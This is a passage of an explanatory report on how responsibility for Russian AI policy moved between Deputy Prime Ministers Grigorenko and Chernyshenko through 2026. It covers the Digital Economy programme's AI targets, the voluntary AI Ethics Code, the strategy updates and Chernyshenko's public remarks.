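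Grigorenko's position became stronger still in 2026. In February Putin created a presidential commission on AI, with Grigorenko as one of its co-chairs. On 6 March Mishustin approved the membership of a government subcommittee on developing and introducing AI, headed by Grigorenko. *The Russian government has established a subcommittee*, by the law firm KKMP, describes the outcome as a three-tier coordination system covering the federal and regional levels. The tiers are presumably the presidential commission, the government subcommittee and regional bodies.

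For most of the period after May 2024, Grigorenko was the deputy prime minister responsible for AI, while Chernyshenko was responsible for AI research and education. Biographies often omit this change. The Internet Governance Forum describes Chernyshenko as deputy prime minister "for digital economy and innovations since 2020", which was reasonable until May 2024 but misleading for almost two and a half years afterwards.

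### The return in October 2026

Putin released Grigorenko from the government in October 2026. On 22 October Sberbank announced that its supervisory board would consider him for deputy chairman of the management board. German Gref, who runs the bank, had proposed him. Grigorenko would manage the bank's relations with the federal government and the regions, including digitalisation and the use of AI in the public sector, according to Российская газета (2026) in *Экс-вице-премьера Дмитрия Григоренко выдвинули на пост зампреда правления "Сбера"*. The supervisory board agreed in November and asked the central bank to clear him, Коммерсантъ reported.

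Mishustin divided up Grigorenko's duties on 30 October. Irina Okladnikova, the new chief of the government staff, took over a large part of them, and Коммерсантъ wrote that the digital agenda went back to Chernyshenko. The government gave only general reasons, such as the effective work of the new cabinet and the president's national goals. Okladnikova was a budget specialist from the Finance Ministry, so there was no strong case for giving her digital policy as well. Chernyshenko had run it for four years and was already responsible for AI research. Returning it to him was most likely the simplest choice, and is not evidence of how well Grigorenko had done the job.

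Chernyshenko is now responsible for state policy on introducing, developing and applying artificial intelligence, according to the government wording quoted by the news agency Prime in *Вице-премьер Чернышенко будет отвечать за цифровое развитие* (2026). His remit also covers the digital transformation of public administration, the conditions for digitalising industry and social services, communications policy, and state programmes for information technology. He supervises the Ministry of Digital Development and Roskomnadzor, the communications regulator, and coordinates Digital Economy, a non-profit through which technology companies deal with the government.

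Агентство «Москва» reported that he received all this in addition to his existing responsibilities. If that is right, he now oversees more of AI policy than ever before, because he had the digital side without science and education in January 2020, and science and education without the digital side in May 2024.

| | January 2020 | May 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | Chernyshenko, as part of the digital economy and innovation | Chernyshenko | Chernyshenko |
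| AI use | Chernyshenko, as part of the digital economy | Grigorenko, as part of digital transformation | Chernyshenko |
| Ministry of Digital Development | Chernyshenko | Grigorenko; Chernyshenko for the mass media only | Chernyshenko |
| Science and education | Golikova | Chernyshenko | Chernyshenko |

The table leaves out the changes between these dates, including the explicit AI order of 2022 and the amendment of December 2024.

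Chernyshenko inherited only some of Grigorenko's responsibilities. The government's wording excludes state inspections from his responsibility for digitalising public administration. Okladnikova took over inspections, along with the provision of public services and the one-stop offices where citizens apply for them, according to the online newspaper Век in *Мишустин утвердил обязанности вице-премьеров нового состава правительства* (2026). Inspections and public services are two of the more obvious places for a government to use AI. A system that picks which businesses to inspect, for example, would need Okladnikova's support as well as Chernyshenko's.

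Other related subjects went to other deputies. Alexander Novak received the platform economy, which includes online marketplaces. Manturov has the national project for automation and machine tools, and Andrei Nikitin has the one for drones. Век also lists electronics production among Chernyshenko's responsibilities, but Prime quotes narrower wording, under which he organises long-term demand for civilian electronics; someone else is responsible for making the chips.

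In November Chernyshenko also replaced Grigorenko as co-chair of the presidential AI commission. The commission coordinates the work of the authorities, the central bank and other organisations on developing and introducing AI, and its members include representatives of Sberbank and the internet company Yandex, Коммерсантъ reported. It is not clear whether he has also taken over the government subcommittee that Grigorenko led, though he would be the obvious choice.

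### What a supervising deputy can decide

A supervising deputy's main tool is the formal instruction to a ministry to prepare a document, solve a problem or report by a certain date. For example, under a distribution of duties from Putin's time as prime minister, the deputy Vladislav Surkov was to give federal bodies instructions on national projects, according to muslim.ru's *Islam-state relations on the path of sustainable development*. A deputy also chairs government commissions and settles disputes between ministries before a draft reaches the cabinet.

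That gives Chernyshenko influence over AI policy. If the Ministry of Digital Development wants companies to share data and another ministry objects, he can call both in and press for a compromise. If a national project is behind on its AI targets, he can demand an explanation. Because he supervises the universities as well as the digital ministry, he can now coordinate training, research and government demand without persuading another deputy prime minister.

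But he can't issue government decrees, which the prime minister signs, or decide the budget, which the Finance Ministry drafts and parliament passes. The minister of digital development, Maksut Shadayev, has the staff who write the rules and manage the programmes. Shadayev has held the post since January 2020 and stayed when his supervisor changed, so he has probably provided more continuity in digital policy than either deputy prime minister.

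President Putin makes the larger choices. He adopts the AI strategy, sets the national goals, decides who sits on the AI commission, and can dismiss a deputy prime minister at any time. Military AI is also largely outside Chernyshenko's remit. The 2020 division of duties gave defence to Borisov, and the defence minister answers directly to the president.

Companies decide much of the rest. Sberbank and Yandex build Russia's best-known models, choose what to train and pay for most of the computers. The state owns just over half of Sberbank, but a supervising deputy prime minister cannot give its managers orders. Chernyshenko briefly had a more direct role as a member of the bank's supervisory board in 2020–21, after the government had bought the central bank's controlling stake. The board approves strategy and senior appointments, but he had one vote among many, so the seat let him see Sberbank's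 plans more than control them.

Grigorenko, who led the government's AI work until October, now represents Sberbank in its dealings with the government on AI, and he will deal with Chernyshenko more than with any other deputy prime minister. He knows the ministries' plans and the people who wrote them. This could make cooperation easier, but it also gives Sberbank an advantage over Yandex and smaller developers that want government contracts. Chernyshenko will be partly responsible for limiting that advantage.

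## What Chernyshenko has done and said about AI

The AI strategy that Chernyshenko inherited in 2020 was based on a draft by Sberbank. Its goals for 2024 and 2030 were meant to make Russia a leading AI power. *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019), an English translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes these goals as qualitative. The strategy called for better research, more data, more specialists and wider use of AI, mostly without numerical targets.

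### The Digital Economy programme

The numbers came from the Digital Economy national programme, which ran from October 2018 to the end of 2024. A government slide deck, *Национальная программа «Цифровая экономика»*, names Chernyshenko as the programme's curator and Shadayev, the digital minister, as its head, and gives a budget of 1,052 billion roubles. The programme included a federal project for AI. The project's passport, which sets its tasks and targets, is an annex to the minutes of a government commission's meeting on 27 August 2020, according to *Паспорт федерального проекта «Искусственный интеллект»*. The strategy was older than Chernyshenko's appointment, but the plan for funding it took shape while he was in charge.

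The project's funding was modest. The national AI portal's *National strategy* puts it at 24.1 billion roubles from the budget and 5.1 billion from other sources. The budget share is about 2% of the slide deck's figure for the whole programme. Most of the programme's money was for things such as internet connections, online services and school equipment. Sberbank and the state-run Russian Direct Investment Fund financed their own AI work under separate agreements with the government.

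By 2024 the programme was supposed to have supported six AI research centres and 1,100 AI startups. Universities were to train 4,600 AI specialists, and another 6,100 people were to take shorter professional courses in AI and related fields. The slides also included a promise, without a figure, that businesses and citizens would be using products based mainly on Russian AI.

The results are clearest for research. In *В 2024 году публикации по теме «Искусственный интеллект» превысили контрольные значения*, the science ministry (Минобрнауки) reported 165 AI articles in top-quartile journals, against a plan of 90. Russia's Hirsch index in AI reached 78, against a plan of 56, meaning that 78 Russian AI papers had each been cited at least 78 times. Russian specialists also had 111 publications at top-category conferences.

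A target beaten by more than 80% was probably too low. The ministry was also reporting on its own work, and papers and citations don't show whether hospitals or factories use AI better than before. Still, research is the part of the record for which Chernyshenko was most clearly responsible. He supervised the science ministry until the programme ended, whereas the AI portal lists Grigorenko as the AI project's curator.

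The strategy changed once while Chernyshenko was still in charge of digital policy, when Putin amended it by decree on 15 February 2024 (Digital Policy Alert, *Adopted Amendments to the National Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence*). DataGuidance's legal notice *Russia* lists new definitions, including "large generative models" and "strong artificial intelligence". The new version also set targets for 2030, including that universities should produce 15,500 AI graduates a year, up from about 3,000 in 2022, and that 80% of citizens should trust the technology, up from 55%. These targets are easier to check than the 2019 goals, though a government can meet the trust target without making AI more trustworthy.

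### Rating the ministries

To keep ministries from ignoring money and targets, Chernyshenko had officials rate them against one another on their digital transformation, the government's term for moving state services and whole industries onto digital systems. The use of AI was one of the 15 criteria.

This was a weak incentive to adopt AI. If all the criteria counted equally, AI made up less than 7% of the score, so a ministry could score well with hardly any AI. A ministry that wanted the points could also introduce a system nobody needed. But the rating made sense as a tool for digital policy in general, since most uses of AI in government depend on records that are already digital and reasonably clean.

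It is unclear whether a low score brought any formal penalty. The pressure was probably personal. Each ministry has an official responsible for digital transformation, usually a deputy minister, and a poor result gave Chernyshenko a reason to call that person in.

In 2024 the presidential academy RANEPA published a separate index that covers only AI, *Индекс зрелости искусственного интеллекта федеральных органов исполнительной власти*. It measures how far federal bodies use AI to work more effectively, and the scale of use is one of its factors. It is a better starting point for learning about AI in the ministries than a general rating with one AI criterion.

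On 12 November 2026, Chernyshenko held the first meeting with the heads of digital transformation since Grigorenko's departure, according to the newspaper Vedomosti in *Чернышенко провел совещание с руководителями цифровой трансформации*.

### The AI Ethics Code

The government took a softer approach with companies through the AI Ethics Code, which large technology firms signed in Moscow in October 2021. An alliance of companies including Sberbank and Yandex drafted the code with the Economic Development Ministry and the government's Analytical Centre. Chernyshenko was deputy prime minister for digital policy at the time, so he was its political sponsor more than its author.

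The code covers only civilian AI. Its signatories promise to put human interests first, obey the law, avoid discrimination and assess the risks of their systems. They should tell people when they are dealing with a machine, protect data, and describe honestly what their products can do. People must remain responsible for the consequences, and developers should not leave moral choices to a system.

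The signatories are mostly responsible for checking their own compliance. Each is expected to appoint an ethics officer, and a commission of participants keeps a register, collects examples of good and bad practice, and discusses disputed cases. Andrey Neznamov, who has chaired the commission, works for Sberbank, one of the largest signatories. A commission led by a Sberbank employee is poorly placed to discipline Sberbank.

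The obvious objection to a voluntary code is that companies face no fine for breaking it, and those that expect to break it need not sign. Defenders reply that early laws would have fixed rules for technology that was still changing, while a code lets companies try out standards that parliament can later adopt. That argument was fair in 2021 but is weaker after five years, because it should be clear by now which rules ought to be compulsory.

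Parliament is taking more interest in AI. Pavel Krasheninnikov, who chairs the State Duma's committee on legislation, decided to make a legal framework for AI one of its priorities. An opinion article from the agency NIA-Federatsiya, *Этико-правовые рамки для искусственного интеллекта* (2026), welcomed the decision and argued that the public urgently needs preventive legal protection from the risks of generative AI.

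In a lecture at a youth festival on 14 September 2026, Chernyshenko quoted the rule in Russia's AI ethics code that a human must remain responsible for decisions based on AI recommendations, and urged his audience to think critically when using neural networks, RT reported in *Чернышенко рассказал о российском Кодексе этики искусственного интеллекта*.

### Principles for science and education

He returned to critical thinking on 9 October 2026, at a technology forum in Innopolis, a new town for the IT industry near Kazan. RIA Novosti, in *Чернышенко назвал принципы использования ИИ в науке и образовании*, reported four principles for introducing AI in science and education:

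1. preserving critical thinking;
2. reducing educational inequality;
3. making the results of assessment more reliable;
4. preserving traditional values.

He explained the second by saying that AI could widen the gap between people who know how to use technology and people who don't. This is a problem for a country with both well-equipped universities in Moscow and small rural schools, and he can do something about it because he supervises both education ministries. The third could mean stopping students from passing off a chatbot's work as their own, or using AI to mark more consistently, which would require quite different policies.

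The fourth principle is the most political. "Traditional values" is an official term in Russia, defined in a 2022 presidential decree. Applying it to AI in schools probably means controlling the answers pupils get from it about history, the family and the state. That could conflict with the first principle, because pupils who learn to question a machine's answers may also question the officially approved ones.

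### The strategy's next version

Most of his other recent remarks come from AI Journey, Sberbank's annual conference, held in Moscow on 26–28 November 2026. On the first day Putin proposed updating the national strategy and approving a national action plan. The next day Chernyshenko confirmed that the government would update the strategy and cited its target for AI to add a cumulative total of at least 11.2 trillion roubles to GDP by 2030, Prime reported. That total, spread over several years, equals roughly 5% of Russia's output in a single year. It will be hard to verify, because nobody can observe what GDP would have been without AI.

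Reports give different end dates for the strategy. Век quotes Putin as saying it is "designed to run until 2036", and Prime gives the same year in its report of Chernyshenko's speech. But Коммерсантъ notes that the strategy signed in 2019 and updated in 2024 covers the period to 2030, which is also the year of Chernyshenko's GDP target. Most likely, 2036 is the end date planned for the new version. That would match the national goals Putin set in May 2024, which also extend to 2036.

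Putin called electricity and electronic components bottlenecks for AI, and warned that the enormous investment it needs might not pay off. Chernyshenko was more optimistic, saying that AI was becoming smarter, more autonomous and, most importantly, cheaper, and that business growth depended less and less on the number of staff, according to Prime. Both can be right, since using a model of a given quality can get cheaper while building the best ones gets more expensive.

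In the same speech he said that the cabinet was trying, "quite successfully", to delegate whole processes to AI agents, systems that carry out a series of steps on their own. The reported remarks include no examples. This claim needs detail more than his others, because the more steps an agent takes without review, the less it means to say that a human remains responsible for the decision.

### Scientists and foreign partners

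According to RIA Novosti, Chernyshenko said on 28 November that AI was unlikely to replace scientists very soon, but that powerful models working as agents were already changing how research is done. He called AI's role as a "co-author" of discoveries the main trend of 2026.

His remark was too cautious for mathematics. In October OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts by one model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Scott Aaronson described an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in computer science, in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). The remark fits laboratory science better. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 British and American scientists and concluded that as AI speeds up some stages of research, later stages such as testing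 become the bottleneck.

His evidence of Russian progress was weaker. He said that Russian scientists had registered more than 30 solutions in several areas of AI, according to RIA Novosti; RT reported about 30. It is unclear what counts as a solution or what registration involves. The figure is far smaller than the 1,100 startups that the Digital Economy programme was meant to support, so it must refer to something narrower, perhaps the output of particular research centres.

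In the remarks RT reported in *Чернышенко заявил, что Россия обладает опытом международной работы в области ИИ*, Chernyshenko said only that Russia has experience of working with others on AI when it came to international cooperation. In September he had invited young scientists from around the world to work in Russia. Sanctions make cooperation with Western institutions difficult, so partners are more likely to come from countries such as Kazakhstan, whose president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, attended the conference with Putin.

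Chernyshenko was asked what he would have AI do if it had unlimited computing power and data. Neznamov had chosen healthcare, including new medicines and faster clinical trials, and Chernyshenko agreed: "Let everyone be healthy." Vesti reported the exchange in *Чернышенко рассказал, какую бы задачу поручил ИИ*.

### Regulation, safety and loss of control

Chernyshenko has said little in public about how the state should regulate AI, and even less about the safety of the most capable systems. In Innopolis he said that the authorities took a responsible approach to risks, but he went on to discuss only the risks in the classroom. He has made no prominent statement about the possibility that people could lose control of an advanced AI system.

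Part of the explanation is that Grigorenko was mainly responsible for regulation until October 2026, and in September he was still publicly comparing the Chinese and European approaches. Russian officials also tend to discuss control of AI in terms of independence from foreign suppliers. When Putin warned at AI Journey that someone could "press a button" and everything would stop working, he was arguing for Russian models, not describing a system that escapes its operators.

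The Ethics Code goes further than Chernyshenko has. It encourages developers to share information about possible routes to "strong" AI (systems with general, human-like abilities) and to work together to prevent the dangers. It also places the use of such systems under state control. Chernyshenko now supervises the ministry that would probably have to organise this control, but neither he nor the code has explained what it would consist of.
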